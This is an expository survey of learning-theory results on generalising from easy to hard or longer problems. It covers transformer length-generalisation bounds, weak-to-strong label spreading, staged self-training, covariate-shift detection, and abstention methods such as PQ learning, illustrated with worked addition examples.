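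The experiments trained transformers with one or two layers on strings of up to about 25 symbols. The tasks included averaging the symbols at every p-th position and predicting the next symbol from earlier occurrences of the same sequence. As the test strings got longer, the loss rose and then levelled off, at a lower value when the training strings were longer. Each task asks for a single output, so these results do not show how errors accumulate over a chain of written steps.

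### When the decisive contexts are rare

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) covers both the number of training strings and their length. It studies fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings, which mark each symbol's position. Such a transformer behaves like a machine that moves through a finite series of states and never returns to one it has left. Training strings must be long enough to take the machine through all its states, or the data won't show what happens in the later ones.

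Let C be an upper limit on the number of state changes needed to reveal any difference between the learned model and the true rule. If the training strings are shorter than C, there is no guarantee. For N random strings of length up to K, the bound on the error at greater lengths is proportional to

1/(N·a), where a = Pr(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C)

Here s is the number of different symbols, and a is the chance of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. With s = 2 and C = 20, a is about one in a million when K = 20 and 0.56 when K = 40. In this example, doubling the length of the strings therefore improves the bound as much as collecting 590,000 times as many strings.

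One task is to check whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared in a string. A string of 14 letters cannot contain them all. If all letters are equally likely, a random string of 15 letters contains them all about three times in a million, and a random string of 50 letters does so about 60% of the time. A training set of 10,000 strings of length 15 would therefore probably include no example of the state in which all the letters have appeared, even though that state is in the support of the training distribution.

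Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on this and two other types of task and tested them at five times the training length. Using longer training strings greatly reduced the number of strings needed, as the theory predicts. They kept only the runs that classified every training string correctly, so the results do not cover models that still make mistakes on short strings. They say the constants in their bounds are too large to give realistic figures for particular models.

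### Finding the context in a longer input

The theorem of Golowich and colleagues applies to tasks in which each output depends on only a fixed number k of earlier symbols. These symbols must lie within a fixed distance of one another, and the model may use only relative positions. The theorem also assumes a bound on a density ratio for where the relevant symbols occur, so it explicitly requires overlap in contexts instead of whole inputs.

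They show that the guarantee can fail without any one of these assumptions. In their example without overlap, the two relevant symbols are always adjacent in training but always have another symbol between them in longer inputs. A model that accepts only adjacent pairs makes no errors in training but fails on the longer inputs. A model that also accepts a gap of one symbol succeeds on both, but the two models fit the training data equally well.

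The theorem bounds the average error at test length L̄ after training on lengths up to L. The bound is on the order of η_L·η_L̄·L·L̄²·δ, where the η terms limit the density ratios and δ is the error of the best model in the class. In a typical case, η equals the length. For L = 50 and L̄ = 500, δ is then multiplied by about 300 billion, so the bound is useful only if some model in the class is almost perfect. Golowich and colleagues did not try to make this multiplier small.

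Locality is a strong assumption, since the digits of a column in a written sum get further apart as the numbers grow. A technique called position coupling gives symbols that belong together the same position number, so they count as neighbours at any length. Golowich and colleagues prove that an idealised version of it removes the need for locality. In experiments where models had to follow chains of variable assignments, a variant of the technique gave good results on inputs up to three times the training length, and results were significantly worse without it. With position coupling, transformers have also learned to add numbers many times longer than those in training, but someone who knows how addition works must first decide which digits belong together.

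The theorems idealise learning and computation in different ways.

| Source | Learning rule | Precision | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Yang and colleagues | Exact fit on all short inputs, with a special complexity penalty | Rounded parameters and attention scores | Any number |
| Izzo and colleagues | None specified; the model must agree with the true rule on short inputs | Finite for one layer, infinite for two | One or two |
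| Golowich and colleagues | Lowest expected loss on short inputs, with no sampling error | No rounding | One attention operation on groups of k symbols |
| Henry and colleagues | Random parameters that fit every training string, or any parameters that do | Every operation rounded | Any number |

Real models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this process for a one-layer transformer without positional encodings. The model tracks a state through a list of actions and writes down each new state. At every step, it must find the latest state and the next action in the text, then apply the same kind of rule.

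If exactly one action leads from any given state to any other, training on short lists is enough for the model to generalise to much longer ones. Many actions may instead lead from one state to another, as when the actions are all the ways of shuffling five objects and the state is the position of one of them. The model then generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length, because it still gives some attention to irrelevant parts of the input, and a longer list contains more of them. It can go further if it also trains on its own solutions to gradually longer problems. Experiments showed the same contrast between the two cases. Seeing the individual steps in training is therefore not enough if the model becomes worse at finding the context as the input grows.

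### Problems that need a new kind of step

These theorems rely on assumptions about the task and the learner instead of overlap between whole training and test problems. They don't cover a test problem that needs a step absent from training. For example, a model trained only on addition has never multiplied two digits, so what it has learned about columns and carries doesn't limit its error on multiplication.

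In another experiment by Golowich and colleagues, the model had to find the marked bits in a string and decide whether an odd number of them were 1s. Models trained on strings with up to eight marked bits were almost perfect on strings of up to 500 symbols, ten times the longest in training. When the test strings had more marked bits than any in training, accuracy fell rapidly, even at lengths the models had trained on.

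We can include new contexts, meaning those that never occur in training, in a bound by counting every problem that contains one as an error. Let q be the probability that a test problem contains at least one new context. If the first and third conditions hold, the test error is at most the expected number of errors on familiar steps plus q. But q can be large even if new contexts are rare. If each step independently has a 1% chance of involving a new context, 39% of 50-step problems contain at least one.

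For sums, it is possible to list the 200 combinations and check that training covers them, but no such list exists for competition mathematics. A level-5 problem may take more of the same algebra as a level-3 problem, or it may depend on an idea that no easier problem uses. The number of steps in the solution does not show which is the case, so estimating q requires other tests to separate the two kinds of problem.

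## Adding a few hard labels or spreading labels to uncovered problems

Hard problems are expensive to label, but experts can often agree on the answers to a few. Even a hundred correct answers from the uncovered region make the worst-case interval much narrower. When nobody can supply any, a learner may still be able to extend labels from easy problems to similar hard ones. The guarantee then depends on whether similar problems have the same answer.

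### What a hundred hard labels are worth

Suppose we draw k long sums at random from the test distribution, label them correctly and count a fixed model's mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate is within √(ln(40)/(2k)) of the true one with 95% probability. For k = 100, this margin is 0.14. Long sums make up half the test, so we know the total test error to within 0.07, apart from the small uncertainty about short sums.

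If the model gets 2% of short sums and 10 of the 100 labeled long sums wrong, its estimated test error is 1% + 5% = 6%. The interval runs from 1% to 13%, compared with 1% to 51% without the hard labels. With 1,000 hard labels, the margin on the test error is 2 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval than necessary when mistakes are rare. If the model gets all 100 long sums right, its error rate on long sums is at most 3% with 95% confidence, so its test error is at most 2.5%.

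The 100 sums must be a random sample of the long ones. If experts label only the hard problems they find manageable, the rest remain uncovered. We must also choose the model before looking at the labels. If we use the same 100 labels to pick the best of 1,000 models, the margin on long sums grows from 14 to 23 points.

### Generalized importance weighting

Fang and colleagues use hard labels for training as well. Their method, generalized importance weighting, needs a large training set from S and a small labelled validation set drawn from T. It has three steps:

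1. Train a network briefly on the training set and fit a one-class support vector machine to its internal features. This machine learns a boundary around the training inputs without needing examples from outside it. Validation inputs inside the boundary count as covered and the others as uncovered. The covered share, α, is an estimate of 1 − m.
2. Estimate importance weights by comparing the training set with the covered validation problems only.
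3. Train the model on the weighted training losses together with the unweighted losses on the uncovered validation problems.

With a correct split and correct weights, the expected objective is

α·E_S[v(x)·L(x)] + (1 − α)·E_T[L(x) | x is uncovered]

where v = w/α is the density ratio for the covered part of T, rescaled to average 1. The first term equals the covered part of the test risk, and the second equals the part that ordinary importance weighting leaves out. Their sum is R_T for every model, a property that Fang and colleagues call risk consistency. In the addition example, v = 1 and α = 0.5. A model that gets 2% of short sums and 60% of long ones wrong has an objective of 1% + 30% = 31%, which is its true test error.

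(The paper's formula uses w in place of v, which multiplies the covered part by α twice and would give 30.5% here. Its algorithm avoids this mistake, because it estimates the weights from covered validation problems.)

A small experiment with four squares shows what the extra labels add. The 200 training points came from the two squares on the left, one red and one blue. The test used all four squares, and the validation set had one point in each. Ordinary importance weighting did well when the colours on the right matched those on the left, but it did no better over the whole test than guessing when the colours on the right were swapped. The generalized method still did well after the swap.

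The main experiments used images. In one, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones, with only the digits 0 to 3 in training but all ten in the test. The validation set had two images of each digit, so the model had only two images from which to learn each unseen digit. Those 12 images carried 60% of the objective. In another experiment, the training digits were all red and the test digits were red, green or blue. A third used 20 broad categories of objects, each made up of five classes, and training included only two of the five. The generalized method outperformed most of the alternatives, which included ordinary weighting, feature matching and training on the validation set alone.

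Fang and colleagues also deliberately moved validation images to the wrong side of the split. The table shows test accuracy on the odd-even task when 20% of the training labels are wrong.

| Share of images moved | Uncovered images treated as covered | Covered images treated as uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 30% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| 70% | 86.8% | 93.6% |

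Treating uncovered images as covered does more harm because the model then uses them only to estimate weights and doesn't train on their labels.

The method needs validation data that follow the test distribution exactly. Fang and colleagues also warn that training on the uncovered validation problems can cause overfitting and make performance on such problems look better than it is. A guarantee for the finished model therefore needs a second set of hard labels not used in training.

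### Wrong labels and checkable answers

If the labeller gets a share ρ of the hard problems wrong, the model's rate of disagreement with the labels can differ from its true error rate by up to ρ in either direction. With ρ = 10% and 100 labels, the margin on long sums grows from 14 to 24 points, and collecting more labels reduces only the original 14. At ρ = 40%, the highest error rate Hase and colleagues mention for specialised physics problems, the interval for the total could still be 40 points wide with unlimited labels.

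We can do better for yes-or-no questions if the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model has error rate e and the labeller has error rate ρ, they disagree at a rate of e·(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)·ρ. If ρ = 10% and the measured disagreement is 18%, e must be 10%. This correction fails if the model and the labeller make the same mistakes. When both forget the final carry, they agree on a wrong total and the model appears to be right. The label noise in Fang and colleagues' experiments was in the training set, so their results do not show how well the method works when hard labels are wrong.

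Some hard problems are much easier to check than to solve. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the shortest path through a maze without loops. To check a proposed path, a program only has to confirm that each move follows a connection, that the path ends at the goal and that it visits no place twice.

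With such a checker, training can include hard problems. One can draw problems from T, let a model attempt each one K times, and keep the solutions that pass. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the model finds at least one solution with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Every problem with p > 0 is then in the support of the labelled data, so the uncovered mass falls to the share of test problems that the model can never solve. The overlap may still be thin, since 100 attempts at a problem with p = 0.1% produce a solution only about 10% of the time.

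A complete checker can also measure the error rate on hard problems without a labeller, but an incomplete one helps less. When Lee and colleagues trained models on solutions the models had generated for longer mazes, checking every move worked much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place.

### Spreading labels between neighbouring problems

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bound a model's error on problems that received no label at all. In their setting, a teacher labels some problems and abstains on the rest, and a student model trains on the teacher's labels. The analysis uses three ideas:

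- **Neighbourhoods.** Each problem has a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text or inputs with similar features.
- **Robustness.** A model is robust at a problem if it gives the same answer to all of that problem's neighbours.
- **Expansion.** Take any set of uncovered problems that makes up more than a share q of all uncovered problems. Its neighbours must make up a share of the covered problems at least c times as large.

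All these shares refer to problems with the same right answer, so a neighbour with a different right answer does not count. Expansion needs to hold only for certain sets that the student could produce, such as the problems it gets wrong.

The argument is short when the teacher's labels are all correct. Consider the uncovered problems at which the student is robust but wrong, and let u be their share. The student gives the same wrong answers to their covered neighbours. If u is greater than q, the student is therefore wrong on at least a share c·u of the covered problems. It follows that

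error on uncovered problems ≤ r + max(q, e/c)

where e is the student's error rate on covered problems and r is the share of uncovered problems at which it is not robust.

A small example has ten easy problems with labels and ten hard ones without, and the right answer to all twenty is "yes". The student always gives linked problems the same answer, so r = 0. The table shows the bound for three ways of linking the problems.

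| Links | c | q | Bound with no easy mistakes | Bound with one easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hard problem has its own easy partner | 1 | 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Two easy problems have five hard neighbours each | 0.2 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Seven hard problems have easy partners, three are linked only to one another | 0.25 | 0.3 | 30% | 40% |

Each number in the last two columns is also the highest error rate the student can have. In the second graph, one mistake on an easy problem can spread to five hard problems. In the third, the student can get all three isolated problems wrong without making a mistake on any easy problem. The bound counts all three as errors, as the worst-case interval does, but no longer counts the other seven.

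We can find an isolated group using only unlabelled problems, because isolation depends only on the links, but we can't tell from them whether linked problems have the same right answer. In the yes-or-no version of the addition example, suppose we link each long sum to a short one that has the same answer under ordinary arithmetic. If rule g′ is true instead, every link joins problems with different right answers, so none of the links counts and c = 0.

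The full theorem allows the teacher to be wrong on a share t < 1/2 of the covered problems:

error on uncovered problems ≤ (1 + t/(1 − 2t))·r + max(q, (e − c·t)/(c·(1 − 2t)))

Here e is the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher. The formula subtracts c·t because the student is right and the teacher wrong in some of these disagreements. Subtracting it requires a second expansion condition, which links the uncovered problems that the student gets right to covered ones that the teacher got wrong. The student must also fit the teacher's labels reasonably well. With t = 10%, e = 12%, c = 0.8, q = 5% and r = 0, the bound is about 6%, lower than the teacher's error rate.

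Few models give every problem the same label as all its neighbours, so Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most problems the same label as most of their neighbours. This version requires expansion to hold even after a small fraction of the links, weighted by probability, is removed.

### A check on film reviews

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. The teacher was a rule that labelled a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", labelled it negative if "horrible" was more frequent, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. Each review's neighbours were paraphrases of it generated by a language model.

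| Reviews | Teacher's error, covered | Bound, uncovered | Student's worst error in five runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 37% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 33% | 29% |

Both bounds held, and both are below the 50% error of guessing. But their values are close to what the formula gives with r = 0, and any reviews on which the student is not robust would raise them. Lang and colleagues also used a heuristic to search for the sets with the worst expansion, since an exact search is intractable. If the heuristic missed a worse set, the measured c is too high and the bound too low.

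Finding the sets of mistakes also requires the correct labels for uncovered reviews, and with those labels one could measure the student's error directly. The check is therefore evidence that expansion can occur in real data, but it cannot replace hard labels in a new task.

The student's features matter too. A classifier that only counts words could copy the teacher perfectly by giving weight to just "incredible" and "horrible". It would then have no basis for judging a review that contains neither word.

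### Problems that contain both an easy and a hard pattern

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the training problems that make this kind of spreading possible. They suppose that a problem can contain an easy pattern, which a weak model can use, a hard pattern, which only a strong model can use, or both. They call the share of problems with both patterns the overlap density. (This is separate from overlap between the supports of S and T.)

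For example, one can solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by trying small whole numbers or by using the quadratic formula. A weak model that only tries whole numbers labels this equation correctly. A strong model can learn the formula from many such labels and then solve x² − 5x + 5 = 0, which has no whole-number solutions.

Their theorem builds on the expansion argument. On problems with only the hard pattern, let ε be the weak model's error rate, d the rate at which the strong model disagrees with it, and s the share of its mistakes that the strong model corrects. Then

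strong model's error ≤ ε + d − 2·ε·s

The theorem gives a lower limit on s. This limit is higher when expansion is strong and when the strong model is robust on problems with both patterns and fits their correct labels. If ε = 50%, d = 45% and s = 80%, the strong model's error is at most 15%. The overlap density does not appear in the formula, but Shin and colleagues argue that it matters because it determines how many reliably labelled examples of the hard pattern the strong model is trained on.

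They tested this on 19 language datasets, with a model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion, and on nine datasets labelled by combinations of simple rules. Nobody knows which patterns a real problem contains, so they estimated them. They counted a problem as hard-only if the weak model's confidence was low. Among the rest, they counted the problems whose features were most similar to those of a hard-only problem as having both patterns. They then varied the share of such problems in the training data.

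The strong model's accuracy generally rose with that share. It stayed below the weak model's accuracy in some datasets, was similar or slightly better in others, and in others approached the accuracy of a strong model trained on true labels. In a synthetic experiment where the patterns were known, most of the gain came on hard-only problems, where the weak model was guessing.

A model trained on problems with both patterns can learn the hard pattern, but it may not. Similarly, a model trained on correctly labelled short sums may learn to add only the last five digits.

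### Self-training on gradually longer problems

Spreading labels in stages may work when a single jump from easy to hard problems would fail. The model trains on labelled short problems, answers slightly longer ones, trains on its own answers, and repeats. Huang and colleagues prove that this works for their one-layer transformer that tracks a state through a list of actions, even when ordinary training generalises only to a constant multiple of the training length.

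The model first learns from true answers to problems of one and two steps. At each later stage, it labels problems twice as long as the previous stage's and trains on its own labels. By the theorem, a model trained up to length 2^k also solves problems of length 2^(k+1) almost perfectly. Eight stages of self-training, on lengths from 4 to 512, are therefore enough to reach length 1,024.

The proof tracks the attention that the model gives to irrelevant parts of the input, which is below 1% of the total after each stage. Doubling the length at most doubles this stray attention, which is still too little to change any answer. The model's labels for the next stage are therefore correct, and training on them reduces the stray attention again.

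The guarantee depends on a very regular task, in which every step follows the same rule, the model learns that rule for all actions in the first stage, and the actions in longer problems are drawn in the same way. The proof also assumes that the vocabulary grows without limit, restricts which parts of the attention layer can change, and uses exact expected losses instead of finite samples. In an experiment with rearrangements of five objects, the model had true answers only for length 5 and trained on its own answers at lengths 10, 20 and 40. After this training, it was almost perfect up to length 160.

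Lee and colleagues tried staged self-training on a wider range of tasks, with small transformers and labels that were sometimes wrong. They used two filters that don't require the correct answers. The first dropped answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because the models tended to leave out digits or steps. For the second, they trained several models from different random starts and kept only the answers that most or all of them agreed on.

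| Task | True labels | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | up to 16 digits | none | almost perfect up to 100 digits |
| Addition, usual order | up to 10 digits | none | accuracy collapsed after a few rounds |
| Addition, usual order | up to 10 digits | length | above 98% up to 70 digits |
| Multiplication | up to 5 × 5 digits | none | 13.7% at 6 × 6 digits after 7 rounds |
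| Multiplication | up to 5 × 5 digits | length and agreement | almost perfect up to 9 × 9 digits |
| Mazes | up to 9 moves | agreement | generalised up to 30 moves |

When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, the five models were right 31% of the time on average. Answers that at least four of them agreed on were right 93.3% of the time. In the mazes, agreement among three models worked about as well as the program that checked each path.

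### How errors pass from one stage to the next

A wrong label at one stage can cause wrong labels at the next. Suppose that when a share b of the labels is wrong at one stage, a share a·b + δ is wrong at the next, where δ is the share the model would get wrong even after training on perfect labels. With δ = 0.1%, the share of wrong labels levels off at 0.2% if a = 0.5. If a = 1, it reaches 1% after ten stages. If a = 1.5, it reaches 11% after ten stages and 87% after fifteen.

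Lee and colleagues call this kind of collapse an error avalanche. They deliberately added wrong labels at round 5 or round 20 of the addition task, then continued for five more rounds. Accuracy crashed only when the errors exceeded a threshold, which was higher at round 20. Dropped digits and small changes to the last few digits, which resemble the models' own mistakes, did more damage than random answers. Models also became less accurate over time on the problems they had mislabelled earlier, so repeated training reinforced those mistakes.

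The size of each stage also matters, because a model that labels problems far beyond its range makes many errors. Lee and colleagues reached 10 × 10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41 by adding several lengths at once. But they chose those lengths using the models' true accuracy on them, which can't be measured without hard labels. They also note that difficulty is much harder to define for general mathematics problems than for sums.

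Neither filter can catch an error that all the models make in the same way. If five models all add only the last five digits of each number, they agree on every six-digit sum, and no answer is unusually short for its batch. Each round of self-training then reinforces the wrong rule, though one correctly labelled six-digit sum would expose it. If a model correctly answers all 300 randomly chosen problems of a new length, we can be 95% confident that its error rate at that length is below 1%, and its answers are reasonably safe to use as labels for the next stage.

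## Detecting unseen kinds of problem and abstaining

A selective predictor is a model that may abstain instead of answering. In the addition example, a model that gets 2% of short sums wrong and abstains on every sum longer than five digits makes errors on only 1% of the test. This guarantee needs no assumption about long sums, because the model never answers one, but the model leaves half the test unanswered. A program can easily apply this abstention rule by counting digits. For word problems or code, however, the learner has to work out from samples which problems the training distribution covers, and a sample of ordinary size cannot show exactly where that coverage ends.

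### Unfamiliar, difficult and wrong

An input can lie outside the training support without being difficult, and a model can get it right or wrong whether or not it is difficult. For example, the model that adds only the last five digits of each number answers 0 to 200,000 + 300,000, an easy sum that lies outside its training support. It correctly answers 58,467 + 67,895, which lies inside the support but requires a carry in every column. A model that had learned column addition would get both right, although the first sum would still be outside its training support.

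Users mostly want to know whether the answer is wrong, which is also the hardest of the three questions to settle without labels. People often use the model's own confidence as a substitute. But *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) reports that a large comparison of uncertainty estimates found they all got worse as the shift between training and test inputs grew. A measure of difficulty isn't enough either, because it would rate 200,000 + 300,000 as safe even if the model got it wrong.

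### Detectors and what they miss

One-class models learn from training inputs alone. Some estimate the density of S and flag inputs where it is low. Others draw a boundary around the training inputs, like the support vector machine that Fang and colleagues used to split their validation set. Still others measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of typical training inputs. All of these methods depend on the features they use. If a one-class model receives only the last digit of each number, it cannot distinguish a ten-digit sum from the sums in its training data. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that when features give different inputs the same values, a test on those features cannot guarantee to catch every covariate shift. A one-class model may therefore miss a word problem that requires a new idea but uses the vocabulary of easy problems, and flag an easy problem that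 is worded unusually.

A classifier that distinguishes test inputs from training inputs is trained on both sets, so it can learn which features differ, but it can still fail if its class of rules is too simple. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example with four points in the plane. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the test inputs also include (0, 1) and (0, −1). The rules are straight lines through the origin, with label 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The training labels give no information about the labels of the two new points, so a careful learner must abstain on both. But any line through the origin that avoids the training points puts them on opposite sides, so no such line can separate both training points from both new ones. A detector from this class therefore misses at least one new point or rejects a training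 point.

The third approach compares several models that all fit the training data. When two of them give different answers, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is more direct evidence of error than unfamiliarity is. However, like the agreement filter in self-training, this approach misses any mistake that all the models share. An alternative is to train the extra models to disagree on the test inputs while still fitting the training data, like the critics described earlier. This finds more of the rules that fit the easy problems but give different answers on the test inputs, though only those that the model class contains and the training algorithm can reach.

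### A test for harmful covariate shift

Ginsberg and colleagues turned trained disagreement into a statistical test called the Detectron. It takes a model that is already in use and a small set of unlabelled test inputs, and works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier to give the right labels on the training data and to disagree with the existing model on the test inputs. With N test inputs, each disagreement has weight 1/(N + 1), so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than one correct training label.
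2. Remove the test inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat up to five times and record the share of inputs removed.
3. Do the same with N fresh inputs from the training distribution. Repeat this 100 times to find out how much disagreement arises when there is no shift.
4. Raise an alarm if the share removed in step 2 exceeds 95% of the shares from step 3.

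A second version replaces the share removed with the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions, which is high when they spread their probability over many classes. The experiments used three datasets on which the shift lowered accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected version of a standard set of small photographs, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and the heart disease data come from several countries' health systems. The table shows how often each method detected the shift when allowed a 5% false alarm rate. The last column gives the best result from seven other methods in each row.

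| Dataset | Test inputs | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 42% |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 20 | 57% | 88% | 51% |
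| Heart disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 98% |

The advantage is largest for small samples with a pronounced shift. On CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is subtle, ten images were usually too few to detect it. With 50 heart patients, an ordinary classifier trained to distinguish the two sets did nearly as well as the entropy version and better than the disagreement version.

An alarm applies to the whole test set and does not give an error rate, but it may help to locate errors. On CIFAR-10.1, the model's accuracy on the remaining images rose as the classifiers removed those they disagreed on. In the addition example, a flexible network could learn to be right on short sums and disagree with the existing model on long ones, even if that model had learned column addition perfectly. The alarm would then mean that the training data did not determine the answers, even though the model was right. Ginsberg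 and colleagues also warn that the test can miss a harmful shift because of the choice of model class.

### PQ learning

A test that raises an alarm doesn't tell the user which problems the model can still answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, define a form of learning that does. The learner gets labelled problems from S and unlabelled problems from T, and it returns a yes-or-no classifier that may abstain. They call it PQ learning, after the letters they use for the training and test distributions. An algorithm PQ-learns a class C of rules if, for any S and T and any true rule in C, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

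rej_S + err_T ≤ ε

Here rej_S is the probability of abstaining on a new problem from the training distribution, and err_T is the probability that a test problem gets a wrong answer. An abstention does not count as an error. The number of examples needed may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

The limit applies to abstentions on training problems because no useful limit on test abstentions can hold for every T. T may consist entirely of problems whose answers the training data do not determine. Limiting rej_S still rules out the trivial solution of never answering.

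Abstention is necessary because of the impossibility results for learners that must answer everything. The learner also needs unlabelled test problems, because every imperfect classifier is wrong on some inputs and the test distribution may concentrate on them. Suppose the true rule labels an interval of the number line 1 and everything else 0, but all the training points have label 0. The interval must then lie in a single gap between training points, counting the regions beyond the outermost points as gaps. If the learner abstains in every gap that contains more than k test points and answers 0 elsewhere, it makes at most k mistakes on the test sample. Without seeing the test points, it could not tell which gaps contain more than k of them.

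### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues also give an algorithm, Rejectron, that PQ-learns any class with a finite VC dimension. With n labelled training problems and n unlabelled test problems, it has four steps:

1. Choose a classifier h from C that makes no mistakes on the training problems.
2. Give every rule c in C a score. This is the share of test problems that are not yet rejected and on which c disagrees with h, minus n + 1 times the share of training problems on which they disagree. Pick the rule with the highest score.
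3. If that score is at most ε, stop. The final classifier answers with h on every input it has not rejected.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which the chosen rule disagrees with h, including inputs not yet seen, and return to step 2.

Disagreeing on a single training problem lowers a rule's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than the rule could gain by disagreeing on the whole test sample, so the chosen rule always fits every training label. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

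The error bound follows from the score of the true rule f. Since f belongs to C and agrees with h on all the training problems, its score is the share of the test sample that h answers wrongly. When the algorithm stops, no rule has a score above ε, so at most a fraction ε of the sample gets a wrong answer. The algorithm also never rejects a problem in its training sample. The region it rejects depends on only a few rules from C, so it is simple enough for standard learning theory to show that new problems from S will rarely fall inside it.

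The theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, err_T ≤ 2ε\* and rej_S ≤ ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n

and d is the VC dimension of C. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, ε\* is about 10% with 100,000 problems of each kind and 1.2% with 10 million. For some classes, no algorithm can reduce the sum of the two rates faster than √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled test problems. In ordinary learning without a shift, the error shrinks roughly as d/n.

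### The assumption about the class of rules

The guarantee holds for disjoint supports. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility results because the learner can abstain and knows a class C that contains the true rule. The yes-or-no version of the addition example shows how much depends on C. Suppose half the proposed answers are right and the others are random wrong numbers.

| Rules in C | What Rejectron does with long sums | Share of test rejected | Share of test wrong |
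|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic only | answers all of them | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary arithmetic and "add the last five digits" | rejects those with a right proposed answer | 25% | about 0% |
| The same two and the reversed rule g′ | rejects all of them | 50% | 0% |
| "Add the last five digits" only | answers all of them | 0% | 25% |

In the second row, both rules label nearly all the wrong proposals "incorrect", so the learner can answer those safely even though it has never seen a long sum. Rejectron can therefore reject less than the uncovered mass. In the last row, the true rule is missing from C and no other rule in C disagrees with h, so the algorithm gives wrong answers without abstaining. Neither the training data nor the unlabelled test problems contain any sign of the error.

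A slightly misspecified class also weakens the guarantee. If the best rule in C has an error rate of up to η on both distributions, no learner can always keep both the test errors and the training rejections below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

Step 2 is another obstacle, because finding the highest-scoring rule is intractable for many classes. In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues used the most basic form of a variant that decides what to reject without using labels. They trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejected whatever looked most like a test input. The training set had eight lower-case letters, and half the test set was the same letters in upper case. In another test set, half the images were near-copies of letters that the letter classifier had got wrong. In both cases, the method made few errors and rejected few letters of the training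 type. SelectiveNet, a neural network that uses only training data to learn when to abstain, rejected 46% of the first test set and got under 1% of the rest wrong. But it misclassified the near-copies in the second, because it never used the unlabelled test images.

### How many test problems get rejected

The limit on training rejections gives a limit on test rejections. The probability of any event, including a rejection, differs between S and T by at most their total variation distance, so

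rej_T ≤ rej_S + TV(S, T)

In the addition example, each short length has probability 0.2 in training and 0.1 in the test, so the distance is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the learner rejects at most 1% of training problems, it rejects at most 51% of test problems. With disjoint supports, the distance is 1 and the learner may reject every test problem. Rejecting them all is sometimes right, as in the yes-or-no sums when C includes the reversed rule.

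Goldwasser and colleagues also give a tighter bound for well-covered problems. Among test problems with a density ratio of at most Λ, the learner rejects at most a share Λ·rej_S of the whole test. Every short sum has a ratio of 0.5, so rejected short sums make up at most 0.5% of the test, and total rejections are at most 50.5%. Adding a few long sums to the training data barely helps. If one training sum in a thousand is long, the distance is still 0.499, and the tighter bound for long sums is 500 × 1%, or 500%, which is too high to limit rejections.

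### Making abstention computationally feasible

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, PQ-learns with a less demanding subroutine than Rejectron's. It first fits a classifier to the training data and splits the inputs by the classifier's answer. Within each half, it trains detectors to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects what they flag. In the four-point example, each half contains one training point and one new point, which a line through the origin can separate.

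The subroutine is called a reliable learner because it almost entirely avoids one type of error. Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning and reliable learning are equivalent, so an efficient algorithm for either yields one for the other. Both appear harder than ordinary learning with clean labels and easier than learning with arbitrary label noise. They can be hard even for simple rules. An efficient PQ learner for conjunctions, such as "feature 1 and feature 4 are both present", would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

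### Refusing the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner refuse the entire test set instead of individual problems. The learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Soundness: if it accepts the test set, its classifier has a test error of at most ε.
- Completeness: if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it accepts.

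As in PQ learning, the basic version assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class. Soundness must hold for every test distribution, but completeness is required only when the test and training distributions are the same. A learner may therefore refuse every shifted test set, which would make it useless for training on easy problems and testing on hard ones.

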